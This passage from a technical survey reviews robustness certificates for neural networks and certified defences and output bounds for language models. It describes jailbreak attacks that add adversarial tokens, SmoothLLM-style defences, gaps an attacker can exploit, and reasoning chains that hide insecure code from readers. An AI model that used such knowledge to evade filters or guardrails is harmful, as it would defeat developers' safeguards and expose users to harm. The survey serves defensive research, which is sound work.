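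The curve is still informative because it keeps falling as the threshold shrinks. About a quarter of the inputs have failures in more than 10⁻¹⁵ of their region. These estimates give no indication of the curve's value at t = 0, the threshold that matters against an attacker.

gRoMA builds on *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), which estimates how likely a random change is to cause a misclassification. Levy and colleagues used 100 images per class and report a probability of at most 0.16% that any class's score is off by more than five points. This depends on the assumption that the scores of individual images follow a normal distribution, which lets them use a narrow range in Hoeffding's inequality. If a score could be anything from 0 to 100%, an average of 99.52% over 100 images would guarantee only about 87%. An error of five points is also far larger than the differences between the classes.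 Misclassified images do not count at all, so the network's ordinary error rate of 6.3% does not lower its scores.

### Generated populations

All these measures need a population to draw from. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, define one with a generative model, a network G that turns random noise z into an image. They train one generator per class and call a classifier globally robust if, for each class c,

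P(for all z′: ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(G(z′)) = c) ≥ 1 − δ.

The region is defined over noise rather than pixels. Similar noise usually produces similar images, so the region can include a slightly different way of writing a digit, even when that changes many pixels a lot. A developer can also generate as many independent inputs as the bound requires.

The guarantee then depends on how well the generator represents real images. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people. Four of the images were unrecognisable or did not get the intended label. One classifier they tested was 99.80% accurate on the MNIST test set, 99.38% on unperturbed digits from a generator trained on MNIST, and 93.80% on unperturbed digits from a generator whose training data included rotated, slanted and shifted digits. Two generators trained in the same way on separate data gave similar results, so the kind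 of training data seems to matter more than the particular sample.

They searched for counterexamples and found some within a minute. They did not measure global robustness itself because tens of thousands of local checks, at up to a few minutes each, would have taken too long.

Li and colleagues instead use a probabilistic program that generates handwritten characters through a hierarchy of random choices, into which experts can build their knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues argue that such a program can keep the inputs it generates away from the true boundaries between classes, where a change of class would be correct. That makes the specification more realistic, but someone has to write a suitable program, which is much easier for handwriting than for street scenes.

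The effect of an imperfect generator can be bounded using the total variation distance between the generated and real distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is at most ρ, a guaranteed probability falls by at most ρ, as *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for a guarantee about optimisation software. With ρ = 0.1, a certified share of 63.8% among generated images would imply at least 53.8% among real ones. But nobody knows ρ for an image generator, and it could be close to 1 if generated images contain small artefacts that never appear in real ones.

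### Independent draws and an unchanged population

Independence can easily fail with real data. Suppose 10,000 images are frames from 100 videos, and all frames of a video give the same result. The sample then contains only 100 independent results, and the margin grows from 1.2 to 12.2 points. Choosing a network by its test results also weakens the bound. If a developer certifies ten networks on the same images and keeps the best, each bound can have a failure probability of only 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the margin to 1.6 points.

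The bound also applies only to the sampled population. Mu and Lim point out that for MNIST this is the handwriting of American employees and high-school students. Earlier experiments showed that fog and similar corruptions can sharply reduce certified radii.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested conformal prediction, which gives a related statistical guarantee, on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that should include the right one with a chosen probability. Without an adjustment for the corruption, the guarantee failed at every severity. One adjusted method met the guarantee for mild corruption, but all methods got worse as the corruption grew.

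Monitoring may detect such changes too late. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. When the relationship between inputs and correct answers changed by 2.5%, monitoring detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

An attacker who chooses the inputs breaks both assumptions. They can look for an input without a certificate and submit it, or close variants of it, as often as they like. Even if only one input in a billion fails, the failure rate on the attacker's inputs can be 100%.

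The bound still holds if the original inputs come from the population and the attacker only changes them within the certified radius, so at least 63.8% remain protected. Tower robustness and gRoMA do not cover this attack because they assume that the changes are random too.

### Certificates that allow a shift

Some certificates hold for every population within a given distance of the original. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a model's error rate is e, its error rate on any population within distance ρ is at most

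e + 2C·√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e), where C = ρ(1 − ρ²)·√(2 − ρ²),

as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √e. The formula needs no knowledge of the network's internals, and Weber and colleagues applied it to large image and language classifiers.

The same formula applies to the share of inputs without a certificate. In the example, this share is at most 36.2%. At ρ = 0.1 it could rise to 50.2%, so the guaranteed certified share falls from 63.8% to 49.8%. At the same ρ, a failure rate of 1% could rise to 5.7%.

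A distance of 0.1 is a small shift, equivalent to about 2% of inputs being of an entirely new kind. That shift could raise the failure rate by at most two percentage points, but the bound must also cover the most harmful shift of the same size, in which inputs that already lacked certificates become more common. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the distance from real data is largely an open problem, so a user may have to guess ρ.

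The Hellinger distance is also unsuitable when every image changes slightly, because the old and new images may not overlap at all. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that turns one population into the other. The model adds Gaussian noise to each input once and classifies the result. If the average Euclidean change is at most d, the model's accuracy falls by at most erf(d/(2√2·σ)), where σ is the noise level and erf is the error function, a rescaled form of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, accuracy falls by at most 8 percentage points for an average change of 0.1 and by at most 68 for an average change of 1.

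The guarantee also covers an attacker whose perturbations are limited in average size. Such an attacker could leave robust images alone and perturb vulnerable ones more, sometimes beyond the fixed radius of a local certificate. The guarantee applies to overall accuracy, not to any single prediction.

Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by a transformation's settings, so a colour change can count as small even if it alters every pixel. One CIFAR-10 model, which used a single randomly chosen colour channel, had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. They leave harder changes, such as weather, to future work.

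Their certificates assume that each image's correct label stays the same. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines a verifier's bound on how fast the loss can change with a bound on the Wasserstein distance, and it also assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels does not change. Unlabelled data from the new population cannot show whether this assumption holds.

### The cost of certifying a sample

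Halving the margin in Hoeffding's inequality takes four times as many inputs, so it matters how long each certificate takes to compute. Most verifiers check inputs one at a time, even when the network processes many of them similarly. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a sound and complete verifier that checks small groups of inputs together.

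BaVerLy groups inputs that activate similar sets of ReLUs. It analyses the region around each input separately up to an intermediate layer, then combines the results and tries to verify the remaining layers for the whole group at once. If this fails, it removes the input most likely to have caused the failure, checks it separately, and continues with the others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking inputs individually, and in the best case it cut the time from 24 hours to 6. With the average speed-up, the same computing time covers 2.3 times as many inputs, which makes the statistical margin about a third smaller.

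Users can save more computation by giving up certificates for individual inputs. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling in randomised smoothing with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of unlabelled inputs so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs both pass the test and have their class changed by an attack.

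Attacked inputs do not come from the same distribution as the sample, so a threshold set for a 5% rate on the sample does not guarantee that rate under attack. The smoothing formula bounds how much an attack can raise the rate. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and a Euclidean radius of 0.14, the rate on noisy copies of the sample must be at most about 2.7% to stay below 5% under attack.

The test approved 56.11% of images, while full smoothing certified 70.06%. The test needed 1 pass through the network for certification instead of 1,950, or 51 instead of 2,000 when counting the passes that determine the class. The 5% limit applies to the average over inputs and samples, so the rate can be higher for a particular class or group. The limit holds only if the original inputs come from the sampled population, even if an attacker then changes them.

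## Bounds on what a language model can generate

The proofs so far concern networks that turn a list of numbers into a class or a score, whereas a language model turns one text into another. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The two steps repeat with the longer text until the program draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

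The same prompt can get a different response each time, so a guarantee has to limit the probability of an unacceptable response. Prompts are also harder to handle than images because they can be almost any length and because a word can't be changed by a small amount, such as 2/255, the way a pixel value can. Researchers therefore measure changes to a prompt by counting the tokens added or replaced.

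Nobody has a formula for harm, so researchers choose an oracle, a fixed procedure that labels each response acceptable or unacceptable. The oracle can be a list of forbidden words or a second neural network trained to recognise insults. A bound then limits the model's output of responses that the oracle rejects, whether or not the oracle is right.

### Edits of one prompt

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often bypass this training by adding text to the request, an attack called a jailbreak. Some attacks use an optimisation program to find a string of apparent gibberish that makes the model comply.

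*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presented erase-and-check, a procedure with a certified guarantee against tokens added to a harmful prompt. The procedure uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the procedure rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

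The number of versions depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The table gives this number for a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, counting the prompt itself.

| Position of the added tokens | Tokens to erase | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of 1 to 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of 1 to 20 | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

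With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure certifiably detects 92% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. This rate is the filter's accuracy on the original requests, so measuring it doesn't require running an attack. A filter that flags everything would score 100%, so the rate of accepting safe prompts matters as much. In tests where the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it correctly accepted 97% of safe prompts, though this rate is not certified.

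The guarantee covers the filter's label, not the model's response, and it holds only when the attacker adds text to a request. If the attacker rewords the request instead, erasing parts of it does not recover the original. The attacker can also start from one of the 8% of requests that the filter misses.

Later methods adapt randomised smoothing to text. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a vote on whether the model refuses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a failure probability fitted to two known attacks. This is more realistic, but the fitted probability may not hold for new attacks, which a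 certificate is supposed to cover.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair the damaged copies, for example by paraphrasing them, before the model reads them. They prove that a vote over N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy does so with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

For ε = 0.05, a single copy must lead to a refusal 89% of the time with 10 copies, or 62% of the time with 100. Voting can therefore turn a modest majority into a reliable one. The theorem does not show that a new attack leaves such a majority, which is the difficult part. Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the share of text changed, and call the factor of proportionality a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a function can change,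 so it cannot guarantee a rise.

A certificate for replaced tokens is possible without such an assumption if the model sees only a random part of the request. Suppose it reads k of the n tokens, and many random draws vote on whether to refuse. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a draw misses all of them with probability

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. Those draws vote as before. At worst, the attacker reverses all the others, so the result is safe if the winning side leads by more than 2(1 − ρ).

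Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, derive this condition in their proof but use a weaker one, 1 − 2ρ, in their theorem. In their preferred setting the model reads 70% of the tokens, so ρ is 0.3 for a single replaced token. The condition from the proof would then require a lead of more than 140%, which is impossible. Their proof therefore does not support the certified radii of more than 14 tokens that they report for this setting.

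If the model reads 10 tokens of a 100-token request, the correct condition allows certificates for up to six replacements. But when Cheng and colleagues kept 10% of the tokens, the model scored only 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 67.9% when they kept 70%. The method may still be useful as an ordinary defence, since it cut one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%.

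*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes the worst case within a given number of edits by solving a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. It certifies that the model does not output the word "sure", which often begins compliant responses. This property is easy to check, but a model can also comply without saying "sure".

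### One prompt, all responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that takes one prompt and computes bounds on the probability P that the model's response is acceptable. The possible responses form a tree in which each branch is the beginning of a response. One run of the model (a forward pass) gives the probability of every token that can follow a branch.

Suppose a user asks for someone's private email address, and the oracle rejects every response that contains it. The model starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "Sure" with 0.3, and "Well" with 0.1. After "Sorry", the response ends with probability 0.9. After "Sure", the address follows with probability 0.8.

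| Step | Confirmed acceptable | Confirmed unacceptable | Unresolved | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the three first tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Follow "Sorry" | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 to 1 |
| Follow "Sure" | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.54 to 0.76 |

The lower bound is the probability confirmed acceptable, here 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The upper bound adds all the unresolved probability, since all of it might be acceptable. The verifier can reject the whole branch containing the address without following it further, because every continuation still contains the address. After these three forward passes, P must lie between 0.54 and 0.76.

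BEAVER always continues with the most likely unresolved branch and stops when none has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that explores the tree one branch at a time can reach the same tolerance with fewer forward passes. The bounds hold after every step, so a user can also stop early.

They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and publicly available weights, on three tasks:

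- **Privacy.** The model gets five names with their email addresses, taken from a public collection of emails from the company Enron, and has to give the address for a sixth name. The oracle rejects any of 3,294 real addresses.
- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program just before a line that is insecure in the original. The oracle applies a fixed set of rules for insecure code.
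- **Toxicity.** The model continues a provocative sentence, and a classifier scores the result.

Each task had 300 prompts, each beginning with instructions designed to provoke a violation. A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on P is below 0.9, which guarantees that the probability of an unacceptable response is above 10%, and as safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9. On toxicity, 54 prompts were risky for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, 142 were safe, and 104 were undecided. For Llama-3.3-70B, 279 were risky and one was safe. Verification took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity.

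On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that draws random responses, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. But that verifier must also give certain bounds, so it can count only the probability of the distinct responses it has drawn. With the same computation, ordinary statistics would often be enough to tell whether a prompt is risky. The limit of 2,500 passes allows 78 responses of 32 tokens, and if 20 of them were toxic, one could be far more than 95% confident that the probability of a toxic response exceeds 10%. Unlike such an estimate, BEAVER's bounds for a prompt are certain and the same on every run.

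The main limitation is length. The responses had at most 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, whereas a page of text has hundreds. If each token of the most likely response has a probability of 0.9, a response of 32 tokens has a probability of 0.034. At 66 tokens the probability falls below 0.001, the tolerance for code and toxicity, so even the most likely response of that length could remain unresolved.

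The bounds are also too wide to rule out rare harm. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the lower and upper bounds averaged 68.4% and 90.8%, which leaves more than a fifth of the probability unresolved. The verifier needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model they can use only through a company's service.

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people often judge a model's safety by reading it. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 chains for each of ten coding prompts and bounded the answers that could follow. For one model, 80 of the 164 chains whose draft code passed the oracle led to a risky answer; for another, 11 of 49 did. In the cases they inspected, the reasoning did not reveal the risk because the draft stopped just before the insecure line, not because the model later changed its approach.

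Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful responses only. They compute the average difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless example responses, then prioritise likely branches whose internal states point in the harmful direction. The bound adds up the actual probabilities of the harmful branches found, so it remains valid even if this direction guides the search poorly.

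For a few dangerous or criminal requests to Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bounds on the probability of harm ranged from zero to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful responses and gave upper bounds between 3.8% and 28.4% at 95% confidence. Somebody who repeated the request with the highest lower bound about 530,000 times would have at least an even chance of getting a harmful response.

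These bounds can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, since a bound of zero only means that the search found nothing. BEAVER can do both because it also counts acceptable responses. Wadhwa and colleagues report that, with the same computation per prompt, their implementation of the one-sided method certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did, and none as safe.

Both kinds of bound depend on temperature, a setting that controls how the program draws tokens. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. For one request to Llama, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduced the lower bound from about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. In three of the four experiments, the oracle was a short list of keywords, so a response containing one of them counted as harmful even if it warned the user that the act was illegal.

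### A distribution of prompts

Sampling can extend bounds for single prompts to a population of prompts, as it did for local certificates in the previous section. Wadhwa and colleagues combined each request with 100 to 200 adversarial contexts and randomly sampled 300 of the combinations per task. The table gives the lower end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the share of the population that is certain to be risky.

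| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

For every model, at least 42% of the privacy contexts are risky. Wadhwa and colleagues give this figure for all tasks in their introduction, but the lowest values are 27% for code and 14% for toxicity.

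The figures are lower bounds on risk because undecided prompts count as not risky, so a low value such as the 13.8% for Qwen3-4B does not prove safety. The populations are also small and artificial. The privacy population has 10,000 prompts (50 requests with 200 contexts each), all variations on a single set of instructions. One server verified 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, so it could check all 10,000 in about 14 hours without sampling. Sampling becomes essential for populations too large to list, such as everything users might ask.

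*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such populations. The user defines a graph whose nodes are, for example, questions or facts, and the program turns random parts of the graph into prompts. It then runs the model on independent samples and computes a confidence interval for the probability of acceptable behaviour.

An earlier certificate, which can also be expressed in this language, covers whole conversations. Its graph links questions that are similar in meaning and intended to elicit harmful answers. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation in which each question follows naturally from the last. The certificate bounds the probability that the model gives at least one harmful answer during such a conversation. Another earlier certificate, for bias, also samples prompts. It tests counterfactual fairness, the equivalent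 of individual fairness for written answers.

Chaudhary and colleagues also certified failures in new settings. Qwen-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, had at least a 90% chance of giving unsafe answers in driving scenarios with right turns in the rain. Using BEAVER to verify single prompts, they found that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

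Most of these results certify that a model is bad, but Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, try to produce a system with a certified upper limit on risk. While the model writes, a guardrail model checks each claim, roughly a sentence. The program deletes any flagged claim and lets the model try again. If the model gets stuck, the program disturbs the model's stored internal state to get different text.

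To certify the system, Kang and colleagues run it on a calibration set of prompts, average the risk that the guardrail assigns to the responses, and use a statistical formula to add a safety margin. With 1,000 prompts, an average risk of 1% and 95% confidence, the upper limit is just under 2%. This limit applies to the average risk on new prompts from the same population.

The same guardrail model steers the text and defines the risk. If it consistently fails to detect some kind of harm, the system lets that harm through and the certificate counts it as zero risk. Using a separate oracle for the certificate, ideally human judgements on a sample, could catch the guardrail's mistakes too. Like other statistical bounds, the limit doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the worst prompts.

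### Every prompt

One can build a system around a language model for which a bound holds for every prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) do this in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a medical chatbot that should not help with tax fraud. Chaudhary and colleagues consider statistical certificates the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed systems, which may be true of a model as it stands.

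The VALID method adds a second, much smaller language model called the guide. Developers train the guide from scratch on texts from the intended domain only, and it never receives the user's prompt. An attacker's prompt therefore does not directly influence the probabilities the guide computes.

Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model answers prompt x with text y, and G(y) the probability of y under the guide. The main model proposes a response y of N tokens, and the system returns it only if

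L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k is a number that the developer chooses. Otherwise, the main model tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer. The rule rejects texts that the main model finds much likelier than the guide does.

The guarantee follows in three steps. In any one attempt, the main model proposes y with probability L(y|x). If y fails the rule, the system never returns it. If y passes, L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), so this is also a limit on the probability of returning y in that attempt. With T attempts, the probability is at most T times as large. The probability M(y|x) that the whole system answers x with y is therefore bounded by

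M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The right-hand side does not contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

If k = 2, T = 1, and the guide assigns a probability of 0.01 per token to a forbidden text of 20 tokens, then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰ and 2^(kN) is 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹². The system therefore returns this text with a probability of at most about 10⁻²⁸. For a text from the domain, the guide might assign a probability of 0.3 per token. The bound is then above 1, so it does not restrict that text, as intended.

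The rule comes from earlier work on copyright by Vyas and colleagues (2023). Their property, near access-freeness, requires that a model not be much more likely to produce a protected text than a model that never had access to it. Emde and colleagues replace the protected text with everything outside the domain.

They tested three systems, each with a guide far smaller than the main model.

| Domain | Main model | Guide's parameters | Examples of forbidden texts |
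|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 33.7 million | Film reviews, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109.3 million | News on other topics |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on other topics |

When k was set so that each system wrongly rejected 10% of texts from the domain, 95% of the forbidden test texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three systems. The medical system had to reject 15% of texts from the domain to achieve a bound of 10⁻⁵ for every forbidden test text. This lowered its score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, from 73.4% to 66.7%, because correct answers that the system rejected counted as wrong. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the score was 47.7%.

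The bound applies separately to each of a very large number of forbidden texts. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in the example could be any of 25 alternatives with the same probability under the guide. This gives 25²⁰ versions of the text, and their bounds add up to 1. The system could then give some version of the forbidden answer every time without violating any of the bounds.

In principle, adding up the bounds for all forbidden texts would bound the total probability of generating one. For forbidden texts of 20 tokens, this sum is 2⁴⁰ times the guide's total probability of writing such a text. The sum is informative only if it is below 1, so the guide's total must be below about 10⁻¹², which is too small to establish by ordinary sampling. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable and instead report the highest bound in a finite test set.

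This makes one of their examples too optimistic. They suggest a bound of 10⁻⁹ for a system that answers ten requests per second and should give a forbidden response at most once a year. Such a system answers about 315 million requests a year, so any one forbidden text would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But a thousand forbidden texts, each with that bound, could together appear about 300 times a year.

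The guide also limits what the system can do. It doesn't use the prompt, so it can't check whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when somebody asks how often a tax report is due, but could give the same answer when asked how often to take a shower. A small guide also may not distinguish a medical statement from its opposite, so VALID can keep a chatbot on the topic of medicine without making its advice correct. A general assistant has no narrow domain, and a guide trained on enough text to cover everything people legitimately ask would probably assign much higher probabilities to harmful texts too.

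A related method bounds the total probability of unsafe responses to any prompt. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses a group of models, at least s of which the user trusts to be safe. In each round, the program picks a model at random and draws a response y from it. It accepts y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to y, divided by the average of the probabilities that all the models assign to y. If it accepts no response in R rounds, it declines to answer.

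The division cancels the probability of drawing y. In one round, the system therefore returns y with probability exactly equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average over the s safest models. Summed over all unsafe texts and all rounds, the probability of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If these models each give an unsafe response with probability 10⁻⁶ and R is 10, the limit is 10⁻⁵. The program needs no oracle because nobody has to specify which texts are unsafe.

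The bound is only as good as the trusted models. If the same jailbreak works on all of them, the bound guarantees almost nothing for that prompt. The system also often declines to answer when the models give the same answer in different words, because each assigns a low probability to the others' exact wording. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) considers the method neither robust nor practical enough for deployment, and proposes a version that detects models unsafe for a particular task and excludes them from the vote.

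### Long tasks and harm the oracle misses

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running programs, searching the web or changing files. None of these methods covers such a task from start to finish. BEAVER's tests stop at 32 tokens, while an agent may write many thousands. One of the earlier certificates that Chaudhary and colleagues describe covers whether an agent chooses the correct tool, but not the consequences of using it.

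Small risks at each step also add up. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, whatever happened in earlier steps, a 1,000-step task has only a 37% chance of having no unacceptable steps. A statistical certificate also may not cover later steps, because each step's prompt includes the results of earlier ones. A web page or an error message can therefore lead the agent to prompts unlike any in the certified population.

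VALID's bound would still hold, since it covers every prompt. But it applies to the text of a single response, and an action can be harmful because of its context. A command that deletes a folder is routine if the folder contains temporary files but disastrous if it contains the only copy of a company's records. The guide cannot distinguish these cases, because the text is the same in both and the context is not part of the guide's input.

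The same problem affects any oracle that reads only the response. The privacy oracle in BEAVER's tests rejects 3,294 particular email addresses, so a response with somebody's home address or medical history would pass. If one response in a thousand is harmful in a way that the oracle does not recognise, proving that the oracle rejects at most one in a million does not make the system much safer. Better oracles miss less harm, but nobody can verify an oracle against a definition of harm, because no such definition exists. The best available check is for people to label a random sample of the responses the oracle accepts, which again gives only a statistical bound for the population sampled.

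## Proofs that use a model's internal mechanism

Knowing how a network computes its output can shorten a proof about all its inputs. The output of the example network, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), never falls when either input rises, so the proof needed only one evaluation instead of interval bounds on 100 cells.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use such an understanding to write compact proofs, which guarantee a network's accuracy over all inputs without anyone having to run it on each one.

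### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A rule determines the right answer for each of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the theorems can be about correctness, which robustness certificates do not cover. The networks, trained from different random seeds, had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

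The networks learned a simple algorithm. The head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number rises by one, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. The largest number therefore usually gets much more weight than the others combined. The hardest inputs are ones like 63, 62, 62, 62, where the largest number gets only 53% of the total weight. A direct path from the last number to the output has almost no effect.

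Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights, and a general argument that this bound is never too high. The strategies fall into three groups:

- **Brute force** runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy.
- **The cubic proof** checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Each position adds its own contribution to the network's preference for a wrong answer. Replacing all the other numbers with copies of the most harmful one can therefore only make a mistake more likely. If the network gets these simpler inputs right, it also gets the original right. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values.
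- **The sub-cubic proofs**, 100 in all, avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They compute the worst case for separate parts of the network and add the results. Some also replace the full table of attention scores with its main pattern, that larger numbers get more weight.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
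| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces the operations by only another factor of 16, and its proved accuracy is a further 25 points lower. Its bound is loose because it combines separate worst cases that may not be able to occur together. For example, two parts of the calculation may both depend on the largest number, but their worst cases may require different values for it. The correction moves the average effect of this number from one part into the other, which doubles the proved accuracy.

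Brute force is feasible for four numbers, so nobody needs the shorter proofs in that case. With ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, but the cubic proof would take only about six times as many operations as it does with four, according to its formula.

The tightness of the bound also depends on the quality of the explanation. Among sub-cubic proofs that keep only the main pattern of attention scores, the bounds were tighter for networks whose scores followed that pattern more closely. An explanation that sounds right but leaves out part of the mechanism gives a looser bound. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest grading an interpretation by the tightness of its bound.

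### Structureless error

Every explanation leaves out some small parts of the network that look like noise. A proof cannot rely on these parts cancelling out, so it has to cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues call this structureless error.

Suppose a unit adds up 1,024 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is usually around 0.32 in magnitude, but the worst case is 10.24, about 32 times as large. If this gap compounds over three successive layers, the bound can be too pessimistic by a factor of 32³, or about 33,000.

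This happened even in the one-layer networks. Their attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a single pattern describes the product very well. Gross and colleagues tried to save computation by simplifying each matrix before multiplying. The individual errors were small, but the bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. Multiplying the full matrices avoids this problem but requires the computation that the shorter proof was meant to save.

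Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to produce compact proofs for deep networks. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, an approach discussed below.

### From modular addition to language models

Yip and colleagues (2024) extended compact proofs to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Wu and colleagues (2025) extended them to group operations, a broader class that includes modular addition and combining rotations. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the work on group operations showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. All these tasks have an exact rule for the right answer, and people had to write the proofs by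 hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder. This is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all layers of a model with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof follows these features through the model and bounds the error after each layer:

error after this layer ≤ K · (error after the previous layer) + new error,

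where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. With K = 10, an early error could grow a thousandfold over three layers.

The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by about 20%. The errors are still too large for a useful proof about a complete language model.

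### Certifying an interpretation near one input

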